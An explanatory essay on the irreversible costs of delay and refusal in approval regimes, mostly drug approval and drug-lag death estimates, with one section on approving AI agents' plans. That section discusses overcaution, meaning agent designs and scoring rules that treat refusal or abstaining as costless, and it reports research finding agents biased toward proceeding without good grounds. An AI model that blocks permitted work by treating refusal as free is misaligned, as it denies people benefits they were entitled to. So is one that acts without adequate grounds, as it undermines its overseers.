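# Irreversible Costs of Delay, Refusal and Inaction in Approval Regimes

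## What approving, refusing and postponing each put at risk

An approval regime forbids an action until a designated person, body or system permits it. Most governments run several. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, or a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design. Professional licences and construction permits work the same way. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to extend the system to the most capable AI models, defines the commercial version as one in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Governments have often adopted such regimes in response to disasters. In 1938, Congress began to require evidence that a drug was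 safe before it could be sold, a year after a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, which its maker had never tested for toxicity, killed more than 100 people.

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, trace an approver's influence to its power to make applicants run tests and its power to veto the result. In their model, the firm and the regulator disagree only about how good a product has to be, but that is enough to make the firm produce more information than it would in an unregulated market. Buyers then use approved products with more confidence, even where regulation has barely improved the products.

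An approver can answer yes, no or later. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats product approval, licensing, permitting and grant making as versions of one "optimal stopping" problem, in which the approver repeatedly chooses whether to decide on the evidence so far or wait for more. Requests for more data and long queues both amount to "later". Silence can mean any of the three, depending on the rules. Under the 1938 law, a drug application succeeded automatically unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days. CEI's *Deadly Overcaution*, an article from about 1990 by a free-market advocacy group that wants the FDA's powers cut back, points out that amendments in 1962 reversed this default, so an application now fails unless the agency finds the drug safe and effective.

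### The four outcomes

A proposal either deserves to go ahead or does not, and the approver either lets it through or does not. That gives four outcomes.

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Would do more good than harm** | Correct approval: people get the benefit | False refusal: people lose the benefit |
| **Harmful or useless** | False approval: people suffer the harm or waste | Correct refusal: people escape the harm or waste |

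In hypothesis testing, a Type I error means rejecting a default assumption that is true, and a Type II error means keeping one that is false. Here the default assumption is that the product does not deserve approval, so a false approval is a Type I error and a false refusal is a Type II error. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), find the same two errors across government, such as when a space agency launches a doomed rocket or grounds a sound one. Which error is worse depends on the case. For medical products, Chaudhuri and Lo say a regulator has to weigh the burden of the disease, the existing treatments and the preferences of patients, among other things.

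The table has no column for "later" because a postponed proposal counts as "not approved" until it is approved. The cost of delaying a good proposal is whatever people lose between when the approver could have said yes and when it does. Delay protects people when the proposal is bad. In 1961, the FDA's reviewer Frances Kelsey was still withholding approval of the sedative thalidomide over reports of nerve damage when news arrived that it also caused severe birth defects.

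### Reversible decisions with irreversible consequences

Refusal seems safer partly because the approver can reverse it. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna. It changed course about a week later, according to CBS News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initial pushback*, and approved the vaccine in August.

An approver can usually reverse an approval as well as a refusal, since the power to veto a product normally includes the power to withdraw it from sale. The maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004. A contested estimate by an FDA epidemiologist, cited by Carpenter and Ting, put the deaths it had caused by then at 27,000 to 55,000. The withdrawal protected later patients but could not help those who had already died. Reversing a refusal likewise helps only the people who can still benefit. Both decisions should therefore be judged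 by what will happen while they stand and how much of that a later reversal could repair.

Formal models of approval can hide the permanent harm that delay causes. In Carpenter's 2004 model, as Carpenter and Ting summarise it, good products may wait but are always accepted eventually, so false refusals disappear in the long run. Carpenter and Ting do count delay as a kind of Type II error in their own model, but they describe it as something that can "temporarily" hurt consumers, although the harm is permanent for a patient who dies waiting.

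**Deaths and permanent damage** are the clearest losses that a later approval cannot repair. If a treatment would prevent *D* deaths a year and approval comes *T* years later than it could have, the delay results in roughly *D* × *T* preventable deaths. Estimates of this kind often start from the drug lag, which is how much later a medicine reaches patients in one country than in another. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the late arrival of one heart drug in the United States caused over 10,000 deaths a year, though Carpenter and Ting warn that the figure had no rigorous statistical method behind it and that they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted it.

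With **windows that close**, the loss from waiting may stay near zero for weeks and then become total, rather than growing steadily. In a trial of more than 40,000 people over 50, Moderna's vaccine reduced laboratory-confirmed flu-like illness by about 27% compared with existing shots. Park (2026), in *FDA Approves the First mRNA Flu Vaccine*, reports that the August approval came in time for the autumn vaccination campaign. Approval the following spring would not have helped people who caught flu that winter. Approvers therefore can't reliably judge the harm of a delay by its length alone, because a two-day delay that misses a deadline can do more harm than a two-month delay that doesn't.

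**Projects that people abandon because approval looks unlikely** leave the least trace, since nobody refuses them. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm with a product in development can submit it, run another experiment or withdraw it, and both submitting and experimenting cost money. Suppose approval is worth 10 to the firm and applying costs 3. At an 80% chance of approval, applying has an expected value of 8 − 3 = 5, so the firm applies. At a 20% chance, the value is 2 − 3 = −1, so the firm drops the product, and the approver has no record of an application or an error.

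Some of this deterrence is useful. In the model, it keeps the worst products from reaching the regulator, which would otherwise have to catch them itself. But it also deters good projects, and that loss is hard to measure because many other things discourage investment. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said in January 2026 that the company planned no new late-stage vaccine trials. Fierce Biotech's *Anti-vaccine sentiment pushes Moderna away from new late-stage infectious disease trials* quotes him blaming regulatory delays, a smaller market and the lack of a government recommendation. Abandonment is the least irreversible of the three losses because a company can restart a programme, although it cannot recover the years in between and may have lost the team.

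Many losses from waiting are milder than any of these. If a firm wants to move its old records to a new archive and gets permission in June instead of May, it ends up with the same archive a month late, and nearly all of the benefit survives. A rough test is whether a later "yes" would deliver the same benefit to the same people. If it would, the only loss is the inconvenience of waiting, and even modest doubts about the proposal can justify the delay. Substitutes reduce the loss further. A patient who already has a nearly equivalent drug loses only the difference between the two.

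### How the approval of AI plans works

The same three answers are possible when software submits the proposal instead of a company. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as running programs, editing records, sending messages or making payments. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes the stages between a request and its effect. The system interprets the user's request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, translates the plan into calls to particular tools, and finally produces an operation with all its details filled in.

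If one component plans, forecasts, approves and acts, there is no point at which anyone can object. The work can instead be divided. One component proposes a plan, and another forecasts its effects, which requires a point of comparison such as an inaction baseline (a forecast of the world if the AI does nothing). A plan approver, which may be a person or another system, then decides whether the plan may go ahead, and nothing acts on the world until it says yes. The researcher Eric Drexler describes a division of this kind in *The Open Agency Model*: AI models generate many different plans, independent critics help to compare them, and other agents carry out the chosen one in small steps with fixed budgets and schedules. The roles are separate, but the same highly capable model could in principle fill several of them. *Never the Number* (2026) sets a stricter rule, under which a component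 that can make things up may influence which action the system proposes but never which action it executes.

Permission for a plan does not automatically cover the final operation, which can differ materially from the plan. Delay makes this problem worse, because the facts behind a plan written on Monday may have changed by the time someone approves it on Thursday.

Answers also differ in how much information they convey. One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* calculated that picking a single plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits (four bytes) about what the chooser wants, while one serious proposal contains thousands of bytes. A bare "no" conveys even less. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent's pause should block the next action, name the missing input, evidence or permission, and lead to a specific remedy, such as a question to the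 user. Such a postponement can end as soon as the missing item arrives, whereas an unexplained one may last until the opportunity has gone.

### Why refusal looks free

*Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, cites two respectable arguments for caution about irreversible acts. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its effects are uncertain, keeping the ability to choose differently later has a positive value because better information may arrive. This is known as "quasi-option value". The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed in 1979 that when consequences are irreversible, people should give disproportionate weight to the catastrophic ones.

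Both arguments, as stated, apply to inaction as well as action. A refusal that lets an opportunity expire also removes the ability to choose differently later, and a catastrophe that an approver could have prevented is as irreversible as one it permitted. The bias arises when a rule requires approvers to consider the irreversible harm from approving but not from refusing.

Published designs for AI agents commonly weigh the risks of acting but not the risks of waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to turn to a human if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a budget. None of these conditions covers what happens while the request waits for an answer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) likewise sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they would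 do if wrong. It does identify one harm from excessive caution, which is that people who face too many requests start to approve them by reflex, including some they should refuse.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, put the comparison into a formula. Their system checks each action an agent proposes and picks the response with the lowest score, where

score = *p* × *c* + λ*k* + μ*q*.

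Here *p* is the probability that the action still goes wrong after the chosen check, *c* is the harm if it does, *k* is the computing power the check uses and *q* is the burden on people. λ and μ set how heavily *k* and *q* count. The possible responses range from immediate execution through various checks and human approval to abstaining. No term covers what people lose if the action never happens. Abstaining leaves no action to go wrong, so if it also uses no computing power and nobody's time, it scores zero, the best possible score. The experiments never used the option to abstain, so their results do not show this problem.

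Ignoring the harm of refusal can change the decision, as in this example with invented numbers. An agent proposes to install a security update tonight that will permanently alter a company's database. The update has a 10% chance of causing damage worth 100, an expected harm of 10. Without it, attackers have a 30% chance of stealing data worth 200, an expected harm of 60, and the theft can't be undone. An approver who counts only the harm from the update would refuse it, treating refusal as harmless. Assuming the update closes the hole, approval has the lower expected harm once the 60 from refusal is counted.

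Giving refusal a score of zero misleads only when the comparison counts the harms of approval but not its benefits. In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator also receives zero for a rejection, but it receives *x* − *k* for an approval, where *x* is the quality of the product and *k* is now the extra margin that a cautious regulator demands. Approving a product whose quality exceeds *k* therefore scores above zero, and rejecting it means giving up that gain.

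Refusing an AI agent's plan can do harm, but it does not follow that approvers should say yes more often. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents are already biased towards going ahead, because training, tests and product statistics all reward finishing the task. They cite a finding that software for grading web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card. In their view, researchers can measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, but have no systematic measure of how often an agent goes ahead without good grounds. An over-eager agent gives its approver more bad plans to stop, but stopping a good plan still does just as much harm.

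## How deaths from delayed drug approval are estimated

Both numbers in the simple formula for deaths from delay, *D* × *T*, are hard to find. Nobody can observe how many patients would have lived on a drug they never took, and the length of the delay depends on when the regulator could first have approved the drug. Most of the well-known estimates come from critics who want to weaken the FDA's power to keep drugs off the market, but these critics show enough of their working for others to check it.

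### Gieringer's estimate for all drugs

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, made the broadest calculation. He was a policy consultant at Stanford University who wanted warnings to replace compulsory approval. He took eleven causes of death that new drugs had helped to reduce, such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia, and estimated how much of each decline between 1950 and 1977 the drugs explained. Together they had lowered the annual death rate by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people. Spread over 2.7 decades and a population of about 200 million (2,000 groups of 100,000), this gives the cost of a one-year delay:

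50 × 2,000 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 37,000 deaths per decade

102 × 2,000 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 76,000 deaths per decade

A one-year delay has this effect because it keeps patients permanently a year behind the latest drugs. On the lower figure, new drugs prevent about 3,700 more deaths each year than the year before. If every drug arrives a year late, about 3,700 people die each year whom the latest drugs would have saved, or about 37,000 in a decade.

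Gieringer then scaled these figures to the FDA's actual approval times. Reports from the early 1980s put the average for important new drugs at 8 to 19 months.

| Delay | Low estimate per decade | High estimate per decade |
|---|---|---|
| **8 months** | 32,000 × 8/12 ≈ 21,000 | 76,000 × 8/12 ≈ 51,000 |
| **19 months** | 32,000 × 19/12 ≈ 51,000 | 76,000 × 19/12 ≈ 120,000 |

The low estimates start from 32,000, Gieringer's total without tuberculosis, instead of 37,000. He treated tuberculosis as optional because the first effective drugs for it came into use just before 1950. His final range of 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade runs from the smallest of these results to the largest.

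The least certain input is the share of each decline that is due to drugs. Gieringer called these shares "best guess" estimates, based on death statistics and conversations with medical experts. High blood pressure and stroke make up about three-quarters of the total, and he could check his stroke estimate. People with high blood pressure suffered 85% of strokes, and treatment cut their risk by a factor of three or four, so treating all of them would prevent roughly 60% of stroke deaths. Surveys suggested that 35–50% of them had got their blood pressure under control since 1950, which implies a fall of 21–30% in stroke deaths, close to what he had assumed.

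Most of the drugs in the calculation reached the market before 1962, when the FDA still decided quickly. The range is therefore a projection of how many lives would be lost to delays typical of the early 1980s if new drugs kept saving lives at the 1950–77 rate, rather than a count of actual deaths. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an online critique of the agency, presents Gieringer's result as a loss of life "in the hundreds of thousands". Only the upper part of his range reaches that level, and only when added up over two decades or more.

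In other ways the range is too low. Gieringer counted only deaths, so the range excludes strokes that left people disabled. It also excludes the effect of drugs that companies never developed because approval cost too much. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the number of these missing drugs in 1973 by predicting how many new drugs would appear each year from the size of the market two years earlier. His model predicted about 41 a year after the 1962 law, but the actual average was 16. Gieringer doubted that regulation explained the whole gap, since the decline began some months before the law took effect and other countries had a similar decline.

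Gieringer compared the deaths from delay with the harm that strict approval prevents. He listed the known drug disasters worldwide since 1950 and estimated that the United States would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 disabling injuries over 30 years if its casualty rate had matched that of other developed countries. He estimated that the FDA's strictness prevented about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case, which is well below his lowest estimate of the deaths from delay.

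This comparison makes the FDA look better than it should because most of the casualties are injuries, while all the losses from delay are deaths. It is also biased against the FDA, because Gieringer used two different baselines. He measured the FDA's benefit relative to regulators in other countries, who also reviewed drugs before sale, but he counted the FDA's whole approval time as delay, as if drugs would otherwise have gone on sale at once.

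### How the starting date decides the result

Estimates for single drugs can be more reliable, because trials measure the benefit directly. The best-known case is beta blockers, which slow the heart and weaken its contractions. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, to prevent second heart attacks, based on a study published seven months earlier. The agency estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so Gieringer attributed about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths to the seven-month delay. He then cited William Wardell's argument that clinical evidence for beta blockers had existed since 1974. Counting from that year makes the delay seven years and raises the estimate to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, about twelve times as many.

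Other writers date the delay differently. Henninger, in *Drug Lag*, counts from 1967, when he says beta blockers were available in Europe, to 1976. Pandolfi's online essay, *The Invisible Graveyard*, counts the three years between British and American approval. Sam Kazman's 2010 article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, starts in the mid-1970s.

| Source | Period counted | Lives saved per year | Deaths from delay |
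|---|---|---|---|
| Gieringer | Seven months in 1981 | 6,500–10,000 | 4,000–5,800 |
| Pandolfi | Three years between British and US approval | 10,000 (implied) | About 30,000 |
| Gieringer | 1974 to 1981 | 6,500–10,000 | 45,000–70,000 |
| Henninger | 1967 to 1976 | At least 10,000 | About 90,000 (by multiplication) |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Mid-1970s to 1981 | Up to 17,000 | Up to 100,000 |

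Some of these estimates measure the delay from too early a date. Pandolfi's figure of three years fits propranolol, the first beta blocker on the American market, which Britain approved in 1965 and the FDA in 1968. That was years before the evidence Wardell cited, so doctors could not have been prescribing the drug then to save those 30,000 people.

Even 1974 is open to dispute. 2 Minute Medicine, a website that summarises medical research, describes the studies before a large propranolol trial, set up in 1977 and published in 1982, as inconclusive because of their design and small size. But Wardell wrote in 1978, in a passage CEI quotes, that trials had "definitely shown" by 1977 that drugs of this class reduced deaths after a heart attack. Whether the FDA's delay caused thousands of deaths or tens of thousands therefore depends on how much evidence it should have required, which the estimate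 is supposed to help decide.

The popular figure for beta blockers is 100,000 deaths. It goes back at least to 2 November 1981, when the *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial headed "100,000 Killed", to which the FDA's commissioner, Arthur Hayes, replied in a letter. One way to reach it is from Kazman's report that the FDA, when it approved the drug, boasted that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. Over six years, that makes 102,000. But 17,000 is a maximum, far above the 6,500 to 10,000 that Gieringer attributes to the FDA.

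A rough check suggests that 17,000 is too high. According to Time's *Hope after heart attacks*, about 350,000 Americans survived a heart attack each year, and about 10% of them, or 35,000 people, died within a year. Saving 6,500 of those people would require preventing 19% of the deaths, and saving 17,000 would require preventing almost half. A Swedish trial of another beta blocker, reported in the trade publication Pink Sheet, found a 36% reduction in deaths over three months. Even if that effect lasted all year and every survivor took the drug, it would save 12,600 people. Deaths prevented in later years could make up part of the difference between 12,600 and 17,000.

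Kazman wrote that as many as 100,000 people "may have died" waiting. A columnist repeated the claim with "might have died" in Townhall's *Here's Why I'm Concerned* (2011), but an article in The Daily Signal dropped the qualifier and stated that as many as 100,000 people "died".

Wardell's own estimate of 10,000 lives a year concerned a different beta blocker, practolol. In *Rx*, a 1979 magazine article, he wrote that it would save at least that many if it were "available and used optimally" in American heart-attack patients. His figure is an estimate of lives saved by the best possible use of the drug, not of deaths caused by a slow review. The FDA never reviewed practolol because nobody submitted it.

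Practolol also appears in Gieringer's table of drug disasters, with about 1,000 casualties in Britain between 1969 and 1975. Its side effects were discovered only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain, far more than any trial could provide. Wardell knew about the toxicity and considered it small and controllable compared with the risk of dying from another heart attack. He may have been right about heart attack survivors. But other beta blockers turned out to prevent the same deaths, so Americans' loss should be measured by how much better practolol was than those drugs, after subtracting its injuries.

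### Slow uptake

The simple formula assumes that every patient who could benefit gets the drug as soon as it is approved, but doctors often take much longer to prescribe it. More than 15 years after timolol was approved, the US government's health-research agency, AHCPR (1997), reported that only 21% of eligible patients in a study of elderly heart-attack survivors in New Jersey had received beta blockers. In UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000), the physician Lee Goldman estimated that practice at the time had yielded only about 55% of the potential benefit. Applying that 55% reduces Gieringer's estimate of 45,000 to 70,000 deaths to roughly 25,000 to 39,000.

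The clot-dissolving drug streptokinase shows how large this effect can be. About 700,000 Americans a year were admitted to hospital with a heart attack, 9% of them died there, and the drug reduced those deaths by 18%. Kazman calculated in CEI's article that it could save 11,000 lives a year, so the FDA's two-year review might have led to 22,000 deaths. Two years after the approval, *FDA Approves Drug That Quickly Dissolves Clots After Heart Attack*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (1989), said that about 20% of the 400,000 to 600,000 patients who could benefit from such drugs were getting them. With the same death rates, that level of use would save about 1,300 to 1,900 lives a year.

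Kazman answered this objection by arguing that a review postpones the whole rise in a drug's use, so doctors would have reached each level of use earlier without the review. Suppose a drug saves 1,000 people in its first year, 2,000 in its second, and so on up to 10,000 a year from the tenth year. A one-year delay then causes 1,000 more deaths in each of ten years, for a total of 10,000, the same as the simple formula gives.

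The arithmetic is right, but it works only if approval sets off the rise in use and use eventually reaches the level in the formula. Use of beta blockers had not reached that level after almost two decades. For blood-pressure drugs, the biggest item in Gieringer's total along with stroke, the rise was set off by a national education campaign in the early 1970s. Only 12% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control in the early 1960s, and the share reached 45% or more after the campaign. If the campaign would have come when it did regardless, approving the drugs a year sooner would have saved far fewer people than the formula implies. Gieringer conceded this, but added that the FDA's limits on labels and advertising may have made doctors slower to prescribe the drugs.

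### Substitutes already on sale

American doctors could already prescribe propranolol while timolol awaited approval. The FDA had approved propranolol for other conditions, and doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label. When a large trial showed that propranolol prevented deaths after heart attacks, the US heart institute estimated that its regular use could save at least 6,500 lives a year, according to Time. Gieringer used the same figure as the low end of his range for timolol. The delay therefore caused only the deaths that occurred because no beta blocker was officially approved for use after heart attacks.

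It is hard to say how large that part was. Gieringer writes in a footnote that nothing stopped doctors from prescribing propranolol, but that they were usually reluctant to use drugs for unapproved purposes. Other evidence suggests that they did not always wait for FDA approval. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* cites the economist J. Howard Beales, who found that new uses of existing drugs appeared in a standard medical reference an average of 2.5 years before the FDA recognised them.

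Wardell thought that people who dismissed the drug lag overrated substitutes. If two drugs each help half of all patients, and the halves do not overlap, having both drugs helps everyone. A substitute can also be more dangerous than the missing drug. Henninger cites an estimate by Wardell that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives and sleeping pills in the five years after Britain got nitrazepam. This estimate at least compares the missing drug with the ones people took instead. Its dates are less certain, because Henninger says the FDA cleared nitrazepam in 1971, while Wardell still listed it as missing from the American market in 1979.

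### Guessed benefits

For some drugs, the number of lives saved per year is little more than a guess. In the early 1990s, the FDA took more than three years to approve interleukin-2, its first approved therapy for advanced kidney cancer, and by then the drug was already available in nine European countries. In trials, 15–20% of patients had remissions of six months or longer, while the drug killed about 5%. Kazman assumed that it might have helped 10% of the people who would otherwise die of kidney cancer, and concluded that the delay might have contributed to over 3,000 deaths. The estimate is proportional to the assumed benefit, so a benefit of 5% would give 1,500 deaths and 2% would give 600.

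The meaning of "helped" is also unclear. A patient whose cancer returns after a six-month remission has gained time, but the drug has not prevented the death. The simple formula counts this patient and a heart-attack survivor who lives another 15 years as one death each. Counting life-years, where one life-year is one year of life for one person, would distinguish between them.

Kazman's figure for misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by painkillers such as aspirin, has a similar weakness. The FDA estimated that these ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 Americans a year, and the drug reportedly prevented about 94% of the ulcers. Kazman estimated that 8,000 to 15,000 people died because of the nine-and-a-half-month review. This assumes that every patient at risk would have taken the drug, and that preventing 94% of ulcers prevents 94% of the deaths. Kazman called the result "a fair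 starting point" and challenged the FDA to produce a better one.

### Time spent on evidence and time spent on review

Even with a reliable figure for lives saved, researchers must decide how much of the wait to attribute to the regulator. According to Wardell, a successful drug in 1976 took nearly nine years from the application to begin human testing until approval for sale. Clinical trials took about six of those years, and the FDA's decision took two and a half. Attributing the whole period to the regulator, rather than just the decision time, more than triples the estimated deaths.

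That is too harsh, because companies would run many of the trials anyway, as CEI's article accepts, and because without trials nobody would know that the drug saves lives. Kazman therefore counted only the time between application and approval. His method is too lenient, because a regulator can also delay the research. Wardell writes that in 1969 an FDA reviewer prevented the drug company Squibb from testing whether aspirin protected people who had already had a heart attack. Five years later, the government's health institute began a $16 million study of the same question. Kazman's method would count none of those years as delay, because no application for approval was pending.

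### Drug lag then and now

American patients waited longer for new drugs in Wardell's day. By his count, the United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania and the 106th to approve the antibacterial drug co-trimoxazole. In a study cited by CEI, 114 of the 204 new drugs that reached the American market between 1977 and 1987 were already available in Britain, and had been for more than five years on average.

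For cancer drugs, the lag has since reversed. Friends of Cancer Research's *20 Years of FDA Leadership in Novel Cancer Drug Approvals* (2025) compares 152 novel drugs that both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency approved between 2003 and 2024. The FDA approved 143 of them first, with a median review time of 207 days, compared with 422 in Europe. Companies had applied to the FDA first for 112 of the drugs, typically by about two months, but this does not explain the whole gap. The FDA was also first to approve 34 of the 40 drugs that companies submitted to Europe first or to both agencies at once. The comparison excludes drugs later withdrawn from sale, so it measures speed but not the number of mistaken approvals.

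Patients may wait for a drug because the regulator is slow or because the company has not yet applied for approval. Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues measured these two delays separately in *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays*, a study in *Health Affairs*. They tracked applications in five markets until the end of 2022 for 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved in 2014–18. All the figures below are medians, in months.

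| Regulator | Delay after first application anywhere | Length of review |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 0.0 | 9.6 |
| **European Union** | 0.6 | 14.1 |
| **Canada** | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| **Japan** | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| **Australia** | 18.5 | 11.6 |

Europe's gap with the United States comes mostly from slower review. In Canada, Japan and Australia, late applications account for most of the gap, although the Australian figure is uncertain because nearly half of the submission dates there were missing. More recent data from Japan show a more extreme version of this pattern. *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in 2024 Japan had the fastest median approval time of six regulators, at 290 days, but that companies typically applied there 727 days after their first application elsewhere. Even if Japan had approved every drug on the day of application,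 patients there would typically have been about two years behind the first application abroad.

Companies tended to apply sooner where the market was larger and the launch price higher. Papanicolas and colleagues suggest that companies may delay applying in countries that assess a drug's added benefit before agreeing to pay for it. If so, government policy still causes some of the wait, but faster review would not shorten that part.

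In some countries, delays also vary with a drug's therapeutic value. In Canada, the median delay before an application was 5.8 months for drugs of moderate to high value and 14.8 months for those of low value. In Australia, the corresponding delays were 8.1 and 24.3 months, but Japan showed no such pattern. Where less valuable drugs have longer delays, multiplying the average delay by the average benefit of a new drug overstates the lives lost.

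## Whether faster drug approval saved more than it cost

An estimate of the deaths caused by approving one drug late leaves out the harm that the same caution prevented by keeping bad drugs off the market. Judging a whole policy requires measuring the harm from delaying good drugs and the harm from approving bad ones in the same units. Economists have tried this for the 1962 amendments to American drug law, which made approval harder by requiring proof that a drug works, and for a series of user-fee acts, beginning in 1992, that made approval faster.

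### The 1962 efficacy requirement

Peltzman predicted 41 new drugs a year, compared with the actual 16. That gap is not in itself a loss, because Congress wanted fewer new drugs if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman therefore had to judge how good the missing drugs would have been.

*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) describes how Peltzman tested whether the 1962 US law requiring proof of efficacy had mainly removed useless drugs. If it had, the drugs that passed should have held their sales better than earlier drugs as doctors gained experience with them, but they did not. Products that the American Medical Association rated ineffective took a slightly larger share of drug sales after the law than before it. Peltzman concluded that the law had kept few useless drugs off the market, and that it cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

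Peltzman's comparison with Britain is partial evidence against Gieringer's doubt that the law caused the whole fall in American drug introductions, which fell by 54% relative to British ones. If the American number fell by 61%, from 41 to 16, the British number fell by only about 15%, so most of the decline was specific to the United States. The comparison cannot separate the law from other American causes. It may also understate the law's effect, since a company that hopes to sell a drug in both countries may abandon it when American approval becomes too expensive.

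Sales are weaker evidence because patients often recover regardless of what they take, so a useless drug can sell well for decades. This is the main reason for requiring trials. Peltzman's account also does not include a disaster on the scale of thalidomide, which the FDA had kept off the market under its older safety powers.

Mulligan looked for cases where the value of an approval is easier to establish, such as generic drugs. These are copies of medicines that patients have already used for years, so keeping them off the market protects hardly anyone from an ineffective product. In 2015 the FDA took a median of 42 months to approve a generic. In 2017 a new law and a new FDA commissioner gave priority to drugs with few makers, and approvals rose from 54 to 73 a month. Competition among generics lowers prices a great deal. The FDA found that a single generic sold for 6% less than the brand,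 but when there were two, they sold for 48% less.

Mulligan estimates that easier generic entry between 2012 and 2020 had a net benefit of about 1% of what the drugs earned under patent. Cheap copies reduce the reward for inventing the original drug, and his estimate depends on the debatable assumption that a 1% smaller reward leads to less than 0.1% fewer new drugs. He cites another study in which a 1% larger market led to 4–6% more new drugs. A response close to that size would eliminate the net benefit.

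### The timing of COVID-19 vaccines

Mulligan's other case is the COVID-19 vaccines. Moderna finalised the genetic sequence for its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and had made a first batch for clinical trials by 7 February, when the United States had 12 known cases. Experts expected approval to take at least a year to 18 months. The federal government spent $20 billion to speed up development and manufacture vaccines in advance, and the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

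Mulligan calculates what a six-month delay would cost in two ways. The simpler one counts only deaths. At 500,000 COVID deaths a year and a vaccine that prevents 90% of them, the cost is

250,000 × 90% × $2.1 million ≈ $0.47 trillion.

He values preventing one death at $2.1 million. He starts from $9.8 million for an average American and reduces it because the people who died of COVID-19 would otherwise have had about 4 healthy years left, compared with 19 for the general population.

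The second method adds the cost of the precautions people take while they wait. Mulligan had estimated that closing all non-essential activity for six months would cost $4.3 trillion and reduce private production by about 25%. He scales that estimate down according to how much production a vaccine would restore.

| Production restored by the vaccine | Cost of precautions | Cost of deaths | Total cost of a six-month delay |
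|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | $0.51 trillion | $0.17–0.35 trillion | $0.68–0.86 trillion |
| **5%** | $0.85 trillion | $0.17–0.35 trillion | $1.02–1.20 trillion |
| **10%** | $1.70 trillion | $0.17–0.35 trillion | $1.87–2.05 trillion |

The estimated cost of deaths is lower here than in the first method because vaccinated people go out more, which offsets some of the protection, but the totals are still higher. Mulligan suggests that either he misjudged one of the inputs or people took more precautions than the risk justified.

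He adds that people denied a treatment usually do something else instead. Many school districts would not reopen until their teachers had been vaccinated, and a fifth of adults put off care for serious health problems for fear of infection. The FDA did not require evidence that either response was safe and effective.

Mulligan assumes a six-month delay and does not measure how long the FDA held the vaccines back. Approval in June 2020 would have come before the large trials had shown that the vaccines worked, and before factories had many doses to ship. By the end of December, manufacturers had distributed about 14 million. His figures are better read as the cost of each month when approval was the only obstacle. The lowest estimate is almost $80 billion a month.

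### How the gains from user fees were calculated

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The fee for a full application was $100,000 in 1993 and $573,500 by 2004, and fees eventually covered close to half the review budget. In return, the agency accepted targets of answering 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of the rest within twelve months, later shortened to ten. The targets did not require approval, since an answer could be a refusal or a list of deficiencies. Even so, the average time to approval fell from 28 months in 1987–92 to 19 months under the first act and 16 under its successor.

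Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, compared the benefits of this speed with its harm. Approval times were already falling by about 2% a year before the acts. The researchers used data on 662 drugs to estimate how much faster approval times fell afterwards, and from this predicted when the FDA would have approved each drug without the acts. They then moved the sales of 284 drugs with known sales data to these later dates and calculated how much value the delay would have destroyed.

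The researchers estimated that faster approval gained drug companies $11 billion and consumers $7–19 billion, for a total of $18–31 billion. They converted this total to 180,000–310,000 life-years by dividing it by $100,000, an estimate of the value of one life-year. They did not count patients who lived longer, so the life-year figure depends on the value assigned to a life-year and on whose gains are included in the total.

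| Gain | Value | Life-years at $100,000 each | Life-years at $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumers only, low estimate** | $7 billion | 70,000 | 23,000 |
| **Consumers and companies, low estimate** | $18 billion | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| **Consumers and companies, high estimate** | $31 billion | 310,000 | 103,000 |

More than half of the life-years in the low estimate represent company profits, including profits on drugs that later proved dangerous. Profits are part of a policy's total value, but they are not extra years of life for patients. The journal version, *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), lowered the bottom of the range to $14 billion, or 140,000 life-years.

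The method also understates the value of speed. Suppose a drug provides benefits worth $100 million a year for 15 years. The method assumes that a year's delay makes all 15 years of benefits arrive a year later, which costs about $35 million at the researchers' discount rate of 3%. That is right only if patients also continue using the drug for a year longer than they otherwise would have. If a better drug replaces it on the same date regardless of the delay, the delay costs nearly the full $100 million.

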